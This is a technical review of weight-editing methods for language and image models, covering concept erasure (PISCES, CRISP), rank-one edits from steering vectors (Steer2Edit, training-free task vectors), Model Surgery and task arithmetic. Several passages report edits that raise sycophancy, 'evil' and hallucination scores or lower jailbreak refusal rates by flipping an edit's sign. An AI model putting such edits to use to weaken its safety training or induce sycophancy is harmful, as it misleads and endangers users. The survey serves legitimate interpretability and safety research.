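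Steering adds a fixed vector to the activations that feed the classification layer. Only one matrix multiplication follows, so steering shifts each class's logit by an amount that is the same for every image. An editor could make that shift permanent by changing the classification layer's bias terms, which weakens Flovik's argument that SALVE has the advantage of permanence here. Lowering the bias for the church class far enough would suppress the class without any knowledge of features. Class suppression in the last layer is therefore too easy a task to show which method edits concepts best. Unlike steering, SALVE has an effect that depends on the image, which lets Flovik compute a threshold for each image.

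CIFAR-100, a set of small images in a hundred classes, was a harder test, and ResNet-18 was about 80 per cent accurate on it. With the same autoencoder settings, the features overlapped more. One was strongly active for babies, boys and girls. Another belonged mainly to aquarium fish. Suppressing it at moderate strengths reduced accuracy on that class with limited effect on the others, but at higher strengths accuracy on the other classes drifted. Steering along the same feature produced a similar pattern, so Flovik concludes that the fault lay in the autoencoder rather than the edit. That diagnosis seems right, but anyone who uses SALVE depends on both the autoencoder and the edit.

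How well suppression works also depends on the batch size used to train the classifier. When Flovik fine-tuned ResNet-18 with batches of 8 to 16 images, he could reduce accuracy on every class to near zero. With batches of 64 to 128, he could fully suppress only some classes, and in a few cases accuracy fell and then partly recovered as the edit got stronger. He suspects that large batches produce more entangled concepts, but did not test this directly. The autoencoder's sparsity penalty also affects the edit, because several features are active for one class if the penalty is too low, and some classes have no active feature if it is too high.

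SALVE changes only the last layer, so it alters how a classifier combines concepts but not how they form. Flovik lists deeper layers, larger datasets and language models as future work.

### PISCES: editing features out of MLP vectors

*Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues, 2025) introduced PISCES, a method that uses sparse autoencoders to edit language models at many layers. PISCES is meant to erase everything a model knows about a concept such as Harry Potter or golf.

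An MLP block's output is the sum of its neurons' contributions,

MLP(x) = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …

where aᵢ is the activation of neuron i and vᵢ is its fixed vector, stored in the output matrix. Instead of deleting whole vectors, PISCES splits each one into features and changes only those that belong to the concept. It does this with an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the block's outputs. Gur-Arieh and colleagues justify using it on single vectors by pointing out that the outputs are weighted sums of those vectors.

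They first found the concept's features. Multiplying a feature's direction by the model's final matrix shows which tokens the feature makes more likely. For Greek culture, they chose the tokens "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens", and a program added close relatives such as the German "Griechenland". The program kept features whose top tokens overlapped enough with this list, and a person then checked them, usually in less than a minute. One feature they rejected promoted "Greece" along with "Italians", "Egyptians" and "Tajikistan". They also dropped any feature whose removal clearly lowered the model's score on the MMLU test of general knowledge.

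Next, PISCES uses the encoder to measure how strongly each MLP vector contains each chosen feature. It edits only the vectors whose value is above a cut-off, set as a fraction of the highest value for that feature. Editing all the vectors would do more damage, because the autoencoder never rebuilds a vector perfectly and the small errors add up.

Finally, PISCES sets the feature's value in each selected vector to a negative number, −s times the feature's highest value in any vector, and rebuilds the vector. Suppose the feature's direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the MLP vector (2, 1) contains 2 units of it, the most of any vector. With s = 4, the new value is −8. If the autoencoder rebuilds the vector perfectly, the edit subtracts 10 units of the feature's direction, and the vector becomes (−4, −7).

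This would be an edit of strength a = 5 in the projection formula, where a = 1 already removes the component. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried values of s from 4 to 50, so PISCES always reverses a concept's contribution instead of just deleting it. For each feature, the change to the output matrix is again a rank-one edit, apart from reconstruction errors.

The right sign for an edit depends on the sign of the neuron's activation, which can be negative. When it is negative, a vector that seems to promote a concept suppresses it, and reversing the vector would strengthen the concept. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore run text about the concept through the model, check which sign each neuron's activation usually has, and flip the edit where necessary.

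### How PISCES compares with other methods

Gur-Arieh and colleagues erased eleven concepts from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and compared PISCES with four other methods. Two were fact editors, MEMIT and the newer AlphaEdit. Of the other two, RMU trains the model to produce meaningless internal activations for text about the concept, and ELM trains it to make the predictions it would make for a harmless alternative. For every concept, the researchers tried 100 settings of each method and used separate questions to choose the best one.

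All scores in the table are percentages of the original model's. The last column gives accuracy on the concept after further training on related text that leaves out the answers, so a high number means the knowledge came back easily.

| Model | Method | Erased concept | Related topics | MMLU | Concept after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | MEMIT | 16.1 | 38.0 | 56.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma | AlphaEdit | 24.5 | 40.1 | 57.0 | 79.5 |
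| Gemma | ELM | 15.0 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 85.4 |
| Gemma | RMU | 21.8 | 77.2 | 92.3 | 79.4 |
| Gemma | PISCES | 14.3 | 84.1 | 97.2 | 51.5 |
| Llama | MEMIT | 24.5 | 58.7 | 92.8 | 100.8 |
| Llama | AlphaEdit | 73.6 | 77.2 | 80.7 | 102.3 |
| Llama | ELM | 21.2 | 71.1 | 98.2 | 103.1 |
| Llama | RMU | 8.3 | 86.7 | 99.3 | 93.2 |
| Llama | PISCES | 7.7 | 87.6 | 99.4 | 65.4 |

PISCES has the best score in every column, but some of its leads are too small to be meaningful. On Llama, RMU erased the concepts equally well and did no more damage to related topics, given margins of error of about 3 and 5 points. PISCES was clearly better there only at resisting relearning, after which the model recovered 65.4 per cent of its accuracy, compared with 93.2 per cent with RMU. On Gemma, MEMIT resisted relearning as well as PISCES but ruined much of the model's other knowledge. The abstract of Gur-Arieh and colleagues'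 EMNLP 2025 conference paper gives the largest gain in robustness as 41 per cent, compared with 38 per cent in an earlier version.

Models edited with PISCES tend to give fluent wrong answers. When asked which area of a golf course contains the cup, Gemma replied that on a pool table the ball goes into the pocket. It also gave the name of Draco Malfoy's father as Lionel instead of Lucius. RMU and ELM more often produced rambling text or jokes about riddles. Fluency gives PISCES better scores on coherence tests, but users may find a confident false answer harder to spot than nonsense.

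Results varied with how well the features matched the concept. On Gemma, PISCES found nine clear features for golf, and editing them left the model with 3.8 per cent of its original accuracy on golf and no loss on MMLU. The seven features it found for uranium all represented something else, such as nuclear matters in general, and the model kept 36.8 per cent of its accuracy on uranium. Across the eleven concepts, better-matched features went with lower remaining accuracy (a correlation of −0.72). Editing more features tended to do more harm. When PISCES edited 17 features for guns, the score on related topics fell to 64.5 per cent of the original.

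Even with good features, erasure did not always last. Relearning raised the figure for golf from 3.8 to 76.9 per cent, but the figure for uranium only from 36.8 to 42.1 per cent.

PISCES takes about a fifth of the computation that RMU does for one concept on Gemma, and further concepts add almost none. This excludes training the autoencoders, which takes considerable computation. Anyone editing a model without released autoencoders would have to train them first.

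### Hand-picked features and knowledge outside the MLP blocks

PISCES depends on a person to approve the features. *CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) automates this step by comparing how often and how strongly each feature is active on text about the concept and on harmless text from the same field. It then fine-tunes the model to suppress the chosen features on text about the concept and preserve its activations on the harmless text. Fine-tuning gives up the one-step formula, but it lets the model learn to suppress a feature in one context and keep it in another. On Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP cut accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology from 68.3 to 30.9 per cent, close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing, while accuracy on ordinary biology fell from 76.8 to 74.1 per cent.

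Researchers disagree about whether PISCES erases knowledge or just stops the model from expressing it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts it with methods that mainly suppress unwanted outputs, because it changes the parameters associated with the concept. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), two of whom helped develop PISCES, instead describe it in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* as aimed at suppressing output in free-form answers. They left it out of their main comparison because it does poorly on multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to recognise the right answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested erasure with free-form questions, so their figures of 14.3 and 7.7 per cent probably overstate how much knowledge is gone.

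This may be partly because PISCES edits only MLP blocks, while the token embeddings also feed the residual stream. Suslik and colleagues used a different method, matrix factorisation, to split the embeddings into features, then subtracted those related to the concept from the embeddings of a small set of tokens, at most 174 per concept in Llama 3.1 8B. This alone cut multiple-choice accuracy on the concept from 84.4 to 45.8 per cent. Adding random noise to the same embeddings reduced it only to 76.9 per cent, so the direction of the edit mattered as well as the choice of tokens. Editing the MLP weights as well lowered accuracy to 29.1 per cent, and relearning raised it only to 35 per cent.

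Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, they often got better results by subtracting more than the exact amount of a feature. On Llama, the benefit kept growing until they subtracted about 50 to 100 times that amount. The damage was mostly limited to words closely tied to the concept. After they erased Valentine's Day from Llama, the model could still describe the scent of a rose, but it got stuck repeating itself when asked for a romantic film.

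## Rank-one edits built from steering vectors

Activation steering pushes a model toward a trait by adding the same steering vector to its activations on every input. A change to a weight matrix can't do this because the matrix multiplies its input, so the size and sign of the change's effect depend on the input. Anyone putting a steering vector into the weights therefore has to decide which inputs it should affect.

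### The parts of a rank-one edit

A rank-one edit has the form

ΔW = λ u kᵀ

A rank-one edit adds λ(kᵀh)u to the layer's output for an input h. The steering vector u is the direction the edit adds, k determines which inputs trigger it, and λ sets its strength. Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), k = (1, 0) and λ = 0.5. The input (2, 1) has a component of 2 along k, so the edit adds 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit of u. The input (0, 3) has no component along k, so the edit leaves its output unchanged. For (−2, 1), the edit subtracts one unit of u, which pushes the model away from the trait u represents.

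The steering vector is a natural choice for u because it lies in the layer's output space. It cannot also serve as k, because the layer's input lies in a different space, often with a different number of dimensions.

One candidate for k is h̄, the average input on examples with the concept. But ordinary inputs usually overlap considerably with that average, so they trigger the edit too. *PAWP-TTS* (2026), which edits a small English–Nepali speech synthesiser, reduces the overlap by using k = C⁻¹h̄, scaled to length 1, where C is the covariance of inputs without the concept, with a small constant added to its diagonal. If h̄ is (2, 1) and C has variances of 4 and 1 with no correlation, then C⁻¹h̄ is (0.5, 1), so the edit responds mostly to the second coordinate, where ordinary inputs vary less. *PAWP-TTS* also compares its edits with random ones of equal size in the same place, to test whether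 the direction matters or any disturbance would have the same effect.

### Deriving Steer2Edit

In Steer2Edit, Sun and colleagues derive u, k and λ from a steering vector v and edit each component of the network separately. A component is either the output matrix of one of the parallel heads in an attention block or the vector that one MLP neuron adds to the residual stream.

The edit must change the output only along v. For any direction z orthogonal to v, the edit shifts the output along z by λ(zᵀu)(kᵀh), which is zero for every input only if zᵀu is zero. This has to hold for every such z, so u must point along v.

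To choose k, they start from the score s(h) = vᵀWh, which measures how far the component already pushes the output toward the trait on input h. They want the edit to be large where this score is large, so they look for the k whose effect correlates most strongly with the score. Choosing k = Wᵀv gives kᵀh = vᵀWh, which is the score itself, so the correlation is perfect.

With these two choices, if d is v scaled to length 1 and k is also scaled to length 1, the edit equals the strengthening formula, W + s · d dᵀW, with s = λ/‖Wᵀd‖. In the two-input layer with weights 3, 1, 1 and −1, dᵀW was (2.6, −0.2), which has length 2.61. A strength of λ = 1.5 gives s = 0.58, and for the input (2, 1) it raises the output's component along d from 5 to 7.9.

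What Steer2Edit adds is a separate strength for each component. It first measures the component's alignment, g = cos(v, Wμ), which is the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input μ. It then chooses the strengths that maximise

Σ gᵢλᵢ − ρ Σ (α|λᵢ| + (1 − α)λᵢ²/2)

The first sum rewards strengthening components that write along v and weakening those that write against it. The second sum penalizes the strengths. Its |λᵢ| term sets small strengths to exactly zero, and its squared term limits large ones. The budget ρ scales the whole penalty, and the sparsity α sets the |λᵢ| term's share of it.

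Each strength appears only in its own terms, so the problem splits into one small problem per component. For a positive λ, the slope of the total is g − ρα − ρ(1 − α)λ. If g is below ρα, the slope is negative from the start and the best strength is zero. Otherwise the total peaks where the slope reaches zero, at λ = (g − ρα)/(ρ(1 − α)). Negative alignments give the mirror image, so the full rule is

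λ = sign(g) · max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α))

With a budget of 0.4 and a sparsity of 0.5, both ρα and ρ(1 − α) are 0.2:

| Alignment g | Amount above the threshold of 0.2 | Strength λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | none | 0 |

ρ acts as a penalty on edits, so the name "budget" is misleading. Doubling ρ to 0.8 raises the threshold to 0.4, which leaves only the first component with an edit, at a strength of 0.25.

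Positive and negative strengths both move the average output toward the trait. A positive strength amplifies a component that usually writes along v, and a negative strength shrinks or reverses a component that usually writes against v.

### What Steer2Edit gains and what it costs

Sun and colleagues tested Steer2Edit on three tasks, with two models for each. The first task was to refuse harmful requests hidden in jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The second was to give a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. The third was to reach answers with less written reasoning. At equal performance on unrelated tests, Steer2Edit beat the best activation steering method by 17.2 per cent on refusals, 9.8 per cent on truthfulness and 12.2 per cent on reasoning length.

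Equal performance here means performance equal to a steered model's, not the original model's. The table gives some of the edits' absolute results as percentages, including later tests on a larger model and on one that also processes images. "Other abilities" is average accuracy on school arithmetic (GSM8K), programming questions and common-sense questions.

| Model | Target | Target before | Target after | Other abilities before | Other abilities after |
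|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Refusing jailbreaks | 49.9 | 88.2 | 35.5 | 28.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | Refusing jailbreaks | 66.6 | 97.0 | 51.8 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Refusing jailbreaks | 73.9 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | Preferring true answers | 40.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 62.7 |

The loss in the model's measured ability ranges from almost nothing to a third. On the 70-billion-weight Llama, GSM8K accuracy fell from 48.3 to 26.9 per cent. The refusals were fairly well targeted, with Llama 2 7B's refusal rate on harmless prompts that look risky rising from 60.1 to 66.4 per cent. Activation steering that caused about as many needless refusals stopped only 60.5 per cent of jailbreaks.

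The truthfulness gain is harder to interpret. When Sun and colleagues dropped the |λ| penalty, the edited Llama 3 8B gave no correct answers on any of the other tests. It still chose the true answer 58.0 per cent of the time on the truthfulness test, more often than the model with the working edit. A higher score on this test is therefore weak evidence of truthfulness unless the model keeps its other abilities.

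Shorter reasoning also lowered accuracy. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Steer2Edit cut the average reasoning of Qwen3 4B from 6,675 tokens to about 4,000. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, the edited model used 5,299 tokens and scored 44.4 per cent, while a variant of the edit with a different k used 8,780 tokens and scored 67.5 per cent.

### Where the edits fall

Each component has its own λ, so the strengths show where the method finds a trait. The edits for refusals and truthfulness fell on a few attention heads, mostly in late layers for refusals and in both early and late layers for truthfulness. In Gemma 2 2B, many of the truthfulness edits were negative, which Sun and colleagues interpret as suppressing heads that promote false answers. Edits for reasoning length spread over many MLP neurons across the network.

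The difference is partly a result of tuning. For reasoning length, the final search used sparsities between 0.05 and 0.20, which almost guarantee widespread edits. For truthfulness in Gemma, it used sparsities between 0.75 and 0.95. Sun and colleagues chose these ranges because they worked best, so the pattern is still informative. They also tested editing only heads or only neurons, with varying budgets. Editing only heads gave most of the improvement in refusals and truthfulness, while editing only neurons gave most of the reduction in reasoning length.

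Editing a single layer works poorly for a trait spread over many layers. AlphaEdit, a fact editor that changes one MLP matrix in one layer, raised refusals on Llama 2 7B only from 49.9 to 50.3 per cent when it was adapted to the refusal task.

Further tests support the rule for λ. One variant measured alignment without correcting for the size of each component's output. Layers with large outputs then dominated the edit, and Qwen3 4B wrote only 21 tokens of reasoning on average and got almost every answer wrong. The evidence for the choice of k is weaker. On average across the two models in that task, replacing Wᵀv with the average input μ raised refusals slightly but lowered scores on other abilities from 34.1 to 27.9 per cent.

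### Training-free task vectors

Making a task vector normally requires fine-tuning. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compute a similar weight change without fine-tuning, using a steering vector, a layer's weights and the layer's average input. As in Steer2Edit, the edit shifts the layer's output along the steering vector, but a different input direction triggers the shift.

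It starts from the singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has an input direction bᵢ of length 1, orthogonal to the others, and a singular value σᵢ, which is the factor by which the matrix stretches inputs along bᵢ. With d for the steering vector scaled to length 1 and μ for the layer's average input, the edit is

ΔW = c · d qᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μᵀbᵢ) σᵢ bᵢ

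The trigger q is a sum of the input directions bᵢ, each weighted by σᵢ, the factor by which the matrix stretches it, and given the sign it has in the average input μ. For a matrix that multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second alone, the bᵢ are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the σᵢ are 3 and 1. If μ is (2, −1), then q is (3, −1).

Perin and colleagues prove three properties of d qᵀ:

- **Norm matching.** It has the same overall size as W, measured by the square root of the sum of squared entries. In the example, both have size √10. The coefficient c therefore gives the relative size of the edit, so 0.05 means a change of 5 per cent in any layer.
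- **Steering.** Applied to the average input, it gives (qᵀμ)d, and qᵀμ = Σ σᵢ|μᵀbᵢ| cannot be negative. In the example it is 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7. With a positive c, the edit thus never pushes the average output away from the trait.
- **Linearity.** For a fixed μ, adding two edits gives the same result as adding their steering vectors first, which matters when an editor combines traits. The match is only approximate in practice, because Perin and colleagues estimate μ separately for each trait.

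A change of 5 per cent can have a large effect because the edit adds up the absolute sizes σᵢ|μᵀbᵢ| along a single direction, whereas the layer's normal output spreads them over orthogonal directions. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, the sum can be up to 64 times the length of the normal average output, so a coefficient of 0.05 could shift the output by up to 3.2 times that length.

The trigger also affects what an edit can do. Steer2Edit only scales a contribution that a component already makes. Perin and colleagues' trigger depends on the layer's weights and average input but not on d, so it can add a trait to outputs that lack it. In that respect it is closer to ordinary activation steering.

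### Sycophancy and other single traits

To build a steering vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, Perin and colleagues paired 20 questions with five system prompts that encourage the trait and five that discourage it. They sampled ten answers to each pair and used a language model as a judge to discard answers that were incoherent or didn't follow the prompt. The judge also scored the final models' answers from 0 to 100 for sycophancy and coherence. For each method, they kept the setting with the highest sycophancy score among those with a coherence score of at least 70.

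For Llama 3.1 8B, they edited the attention output matrices of six middle layers with a coefficient of 0.05. The results were:

| Method | Sycophancy score | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 3.6 | 68.3 | 77.1 |
| Activation steering | 63.9 | 67.3 | 75.4 |
| Steer2Edit | 81.4 | 63.4 | 73.8 |
| Training-free task vector | 94.6 | 68.2 | 74.5 |
| Task vector from fine-tuning | 89.6 | 65.9 | 76.0 |

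The training-free edit had the strongest effect. It left the MMLU score almost unchanged but lowered the arithmetic score by 2.6 points. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the same method raised the sycophancy score from 4.4 to 89.8, while activation steering raised it to 90.5.

The method raised the score for "evil" answers from 0 to 63.3 on Llama, compared with 26.7 for Steer2Edit. This fits the difference in triggers, since there is little to amplify when a model almost never shows a trait. But the evil edit's coherence was 70.6, barely above the cut-off. The method also raised the score for hallucination, meaning confident invention of facts, from 17.0 to 98.6, compared with 89.3 for Steer2Edit. However, Steer2Edit did less damage, with a coherence of 86.6 against 73.9 and a GSM8K score of 76.3 against 73.4.

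Reversing the sign of c suppresses a trait. With system prompts that encouraged sycophancy, unedited Llama scored 92.1 for sycophancy. The reversed edit lowered this to 14.6 and kept GSM8K at 77.0 per cent. Steer2Edit lowered sycophancy further, to 5.3, but MMLU fell to 62.2 per cent. Edits against one trait also affect other traits.

The method also worked on newer models. On the 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3, it raised the sycophancy score from 4.3 to 96.1, with a loss of about 0.2 points on GSM8K and almost none on MMLU. The location of the edit matters more than the choice of model. Editing MLP matrices instead of attention matrices gave weaker control and less coherent answers, and edits to middle layers had the strongest effect.

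The results also depend heavily on the test. Unedited Llama scored 3.6 for sycophancy with the judge, but 95.3 on a standard set of questions in which users first state an opinion about language-processing research. The edit raised the latter score only to 97.9, and it lowered the score on a similar set about politics from 83.5 to 82.7. The jump from 3.6 to 94.6 therefore measures sycophancy only on the judge's open-ended questions.

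### Why the two papers rank the methods differently

Perin and colleagues report that Steer2Edit lowers Llama 3.1's MMLU score by 4.3 to 4.9 points when it strengthens a trait. Sun and colleagues present Steer2Edit as the method with the best balance between control and lost ability. These results conflict less than they seem to, because Sun and colleagues also report losses, including 3.1 points on Llama 3 8B, 7.5 on Llama 2 7B and 16.1 on the 70-billion-weight version. They compared Steer2Edit mainly with activation steering, which often reduced ability even more for the same gain. They did not test on MMLU, and their paper came out before training-free task vectors.

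Tuning probably accounts for part of the gap between the two methods. Sun and colleagues searched a coarse grid of settings and then a finer one around the promising values. Perin and colleagues ran the coarse grid of 125 combinations, then fully tested the best three. For sycophancy on Llama, they chose a sparsity of 0.1 and a neuron budget of 0.5, so every neuron with an alignment above 0.05 received an edit. In Sun and colleagues' final search for truthfulness on Llama 3 8B, that threshold lay between 0.09 and 0.35. Less selective edits disturb more of the network, and Sun and colleagues had already shown that edits without the sparsity penalty can destroy a model's abilities.

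The selection rule also favoured strong edits, because it selected for the highest trait score regardless of MMLU. This rule applied to every method, but the training-free edit also had the advantage of using layers that earlier research had found most responsive for each trait, while Steer2Edit had to spread its edits over the whole network.

Even the labels on the examples can change the result. Sun and colleagues had two language models separately label answers as truthful or false, and the models agreed on 83.8 per cent of them. With the first model's labels, the edit raised the truthfulness score of Llama 3 8B to 53.1 per cent but lowered its score on other abilities by 3.1 points. With the second model's labels, the truthfulness score reached 50.6 per cent and the score on other abilities rose by 0.5 points. A four-point loss on one benchmark therefore reflects a particular combination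 of trait, labels and settings. The ranking would be more convincing if a third group tuned both methods equally thoroughly.

### Model Surgery: changing when neurons switch on

*Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024; published at NAACL 2025) edits a matrix that reads from the residual stream, whereas the methods so far edit matrices that write to it. In Llama's MLP blocks, this matrix is the gate projection, which helps determine how active each neuron is. Each row belongs to one neuron, whose gate opens when the input points along that row.

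Their concept direction comes from a probe, a linear classifier trained to recognise toxic text from the model's activations. The probe was right 89.8 per cent of the time on new text. From 352,256 rows in Llama 2 7B, they picked the 16,384 that pointed most strongly away from the toxic direction, since those neurons tend to be inactive when the model produces toxic text. They then added a multiple of the direction to each row, which changes about 67 million weights, or 1 per cent of the model.

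In each layer this is again a rank-one edit, where k is the toxic direction and u is a list of ones and zeros that marks the selected neurons. When the input points toward toxicity, the edit activates neurons that would otherwise have stayed inactive, but it does not control what those neurons output. Wang and colleagues suppose that activating them moves the model's output away from toxic text, but acknowledge that they have not fully explored why the method works.

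Toxicity fell from 51.4 to 5.17 per cent on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic continuations, and from 79.1 to 39.9 per cent on ToxiGen, which covers statements about minority groups. The MMLU score stayed at 41.7 per cent, and the GSM8K score fell from 14.6 to 14.4. The average score on four ability tests fell from 35.9 to 34.9, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 6.10 to 6.53. Wang and colleagues attribute the small losses to the choice of k, since the toxic direction is almost orthogonal to the average activation on prompts such as arithmetic problems.

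Their controls show that both k and u matter:

| Edit to Llama 2 7B | RealToxicityPrompts (%) | ToxiGen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.4 | 79.1 |
| Random direction, selected rows | 41.2 | 76.9 |
| Toxic direction, random rows | 15.0 | 74.5 |
| Toxic direction, selected rows | 5.17 | 39.9 |

On the first benchmark, adding the toxic direction to random rows achieves most of the reduction in toxicity. Choosing the rows carefully has a large benefit only on ToxiGen.

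They also tried the edit on the other weight matrices. Editing the MLP output matrix, the next best choice, lowered toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts only to 26.0 per cent, and editing the attention output matrix left it at 52.5 per cent. Perin and colleagues got their best results from the attention output matrix, but with a different formula, so the best matrix to edit depends on the formula used.

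On the chat version of Llama 2, Wang and colleagues' edit raised the refusal rate for jailbreaks from 64.6 to 77.4 per cent, while flipping the edit's sign lowered it to 49.5 per cent. A low toxicity score is weak evidence that a sentence still makes sense. In one of their examples, a feminist berates a man and calls him a "sexist pig", but the model edited at full strength has her call him a "suffering male artist".

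### WAQS: when one direction is too few

Some traits respond poorly to any single direction, and a rank-one edit built from a steering vector has the same weakness. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) computed steering vectors from seven types of training prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions, but they tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours, and the size of their effect varied widely with all seven prompt types. Better examples are therefore unlikely to fix the problem. The paper concludes that the less steerable behaviours appear to need non-linear or higher-rank interventions.

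*WAQS*, from October 2026, goes one step beyond a single direction. It trains a quadratic probe, which scores an activation x for a concept by

f(x) = xᵀPx + pᵀx + b

where P is a symmetric matrix, p a vector and b a number. The direction in which this score rises fastest is its gradient, 2Px + p. Moving the activation a steps along it gives

x′ = x + a(2Px + p) = (I + 2aP)x + ap

This is a matrix multiplication plus a constant. If a layer with weights W and constant term β produces x, an editor can store the operation in the layer by replacing W with (I + 2aP)W and β with (I + 2aP)β + ap. Ordinary steering is the case P = 0, which leaves only the added constant. Projection is the case P = −½vvᵀ and p = 0, which gives x′ = (I − a vvᵀ)x, the formula for removing a concept direction.

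*WAQS* proves that this method cannot extend beyond quadratic scores. A smooth score whose gradient has the form "matrix times x plus a constant" must be a polynomial of degree two or less. A more complicated probe would need its gradient recomputed for every token.

The quadratic term makes the push depend on the activation's current value. Suppose that along one direction, activations with the concept average 3 with a variance of 1, and those without it average 0 with a variance of 4. If both groups are normally distributed, the gradient is (3 − x)/1 − (0 − x)/4 = 3 − 0.75x. An activation of 0 gets a push of 3, one of 2 gets a push of 1.5, and one of 4 gets none. A fixed steering vector would push all three equally and could drive the last one far outside the usual range. If the variances were equal, the terms in x would cancel and leave a fixed vector.

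In a real layer, P could have millions of entries, so *WAQS* builds it from a few vectors. The simplest version uses two vectors, m and n, with P = ½(mnᵀ + nmᵀ), and adds a(mnᵀ + nmᵀ)W to W. This is the sum of two rank-one edits.

The gains are modest. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B picked the true answer from several options 35.4 per cent of the time with the quadratic probe and 33.8 per cent with a difference of means, and the margins of error overlap. The share of its free-form answers judged true was 41.6 per cent, compared with 39.5. The model also became worse at predicting ordinary text, with a loss of 2.41 compared with 2.17. On two-option sycophancy questions, the quadratic edit lowered the model's lean toward the sycophantic answer by 0.078 on a scale from −1 to 1, about twice the effect of a linear probe. When used to increase the lean, it added 0.032, compared with 0.005.

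To isolate the reason for the improvement, *WAQS* replaced the varying push with its average over the training examples and kept everything else the same. Accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell to 33.7 per cent, level with the linear methods, so the benefit comes from adapting to the input and not from finding a better fixed direction. The benefit also does not require a more accurate classifier. For refusals, the simplest quadratic probe classified 88.9 per cent of prompts correctly, compared with 92.9 per cent for a linear probe, but steered at least as well against all three jailbreak methods.

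An exact weight edit is possible only where a suitable matrix is next to the activation. The part of the residual stream that bypasses each block has no such matrix, so changing the stream itself with a quadratic probe generally requires extra computation every time the model runs.

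## Adding, subtracting and combining weight differences

An editor who builds a rank-one edit from a steering vector has to choose which layers and matrices to change and which inputs trigger the edit. In fine-tuning, gradient descent determines these. Subtracting the original weights from the fine-tuned weights gives a task vector, which an editor can scale, reverse or add to other task vectors.

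### Task vectors

Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, introduced this approach. If θ₀ stands for the starting weights and θ₁ for the fine-tuned ones, the task vector and the edit are

τ = θ₁ − θ₀

θ′ = θ₀ + λτ

If fine-tuning raises one weight from 0.30 to 0.34, its entry in τ is 0.04. Setting λ to 1 gives the fine-tuned value, setting it to 0.5 gives 0.32, and setting it to −1 gives 0.26.

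Apart from the fine-tuning run, the edit requires only one addition per weight. Both models must have the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues combined only models fine-tuned from the same starting weights.

They first tried subtraction on CLIP, an image classifier that takes its class names as text. They fine-tuned it separately on eight tasks, such as recognising traffic signs and satellite photographs, and subtracted each task vector from the original model. ImageNet, a general image test, served as the control. The largest CLIP model gave these average accuracies:

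| Model | Target tasks (%) | ImageNet (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.8 | 75.5 |
| Fine-tuned on the task | 94.0 | 72.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 |
| Random vector of equal size | 60.9 | 72.9 |
| Trained to get the task wrong | 3.9 | 16.3 |

The random vector barely affected the target tasks, so the direction of the change mattered, not just its size. Subtraction also worked on a language model, GPT-2 Large. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned it on highly toxic online comments and subtracted the task vector, which reduced the share of toxic outputs from 4.8 to 0.8 per cent and raised perplexity from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on non-toxic comments instead did slightly worse, with 1.8 per cent toxic outputs and a perplexity of 17.2.

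Adding two of the image task vectors gave a single model that averaged 98.9 per cent of the accuracy of the two separate fine-tuned models. Adding all eight gave 91.2 per cent. Task vectors can also form analogies like "man is to woman as king is to queen". To classify the sentiment of Yelp reviews without labelled examples, Ilharco and colleagues took the vector for labelled Amazon reviews, added one for unlabelled Yelp text and subtracted one for unlabelled Amazon text. With the smallest model they tried, accuracy rose from 88.6 to 89.9 per cent, about half of what training on labelled Yelp reviews would have gained. With the largest, it rose by 0.1 percentage points.

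### Fine-tuning toward a trait and toward its opposite

Because a task vector contains everything the model learned in fine-tuning, one made from sycophantic answers also reflects their usual length, topics and phrasing. Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, published at ICLR 2026, try to cancel these by-products by fine-tuning twice, once toward the trait and once toward its opposite. Their method, contrastive weight steering, uses the difference between the two changes:

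w = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

Suppose the first run changes two weights by (5, 2) and the second changes them by (−3, 2). The difference is (8, 0), so the shared change cancels. A difference of means removes shared content from activations in the same way. The method needs a second fine-tuning run, and anything the two runs learn differently stays in w, even if it is unrelated to the trait.

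To get training data, Fierro and Roger used a system prompt to instruct a model to show the trait while answering simple questions, then used another to instruct it to show the opposite. They then removed the system prompts and trained one copy of the model on each set of answers, so that each copy learned to show the behaviour without a prompt. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that learns a low-rank change to each matrix.

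They tested the result on sycophancy questions that differed more from the training data than those in earlier work on activation steering. Activation steering was surprisingly weak on these questions, and weight steering worked better, especially at changing the content of an answer and not only its tone. In another experiment, they trained a model on greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user always suggests the right answer, which teaches the model to defer to the user. Weight steering was also better at counteracting this deference in the test, where the user's suggestion was always wrong.

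For an "evil" trait, activation steering generalized less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical and unethical actions. When the model reasoned before answering, it also caused more mismatches between the reasoning and the final choice, although this depended heavily on the exact format of the question.

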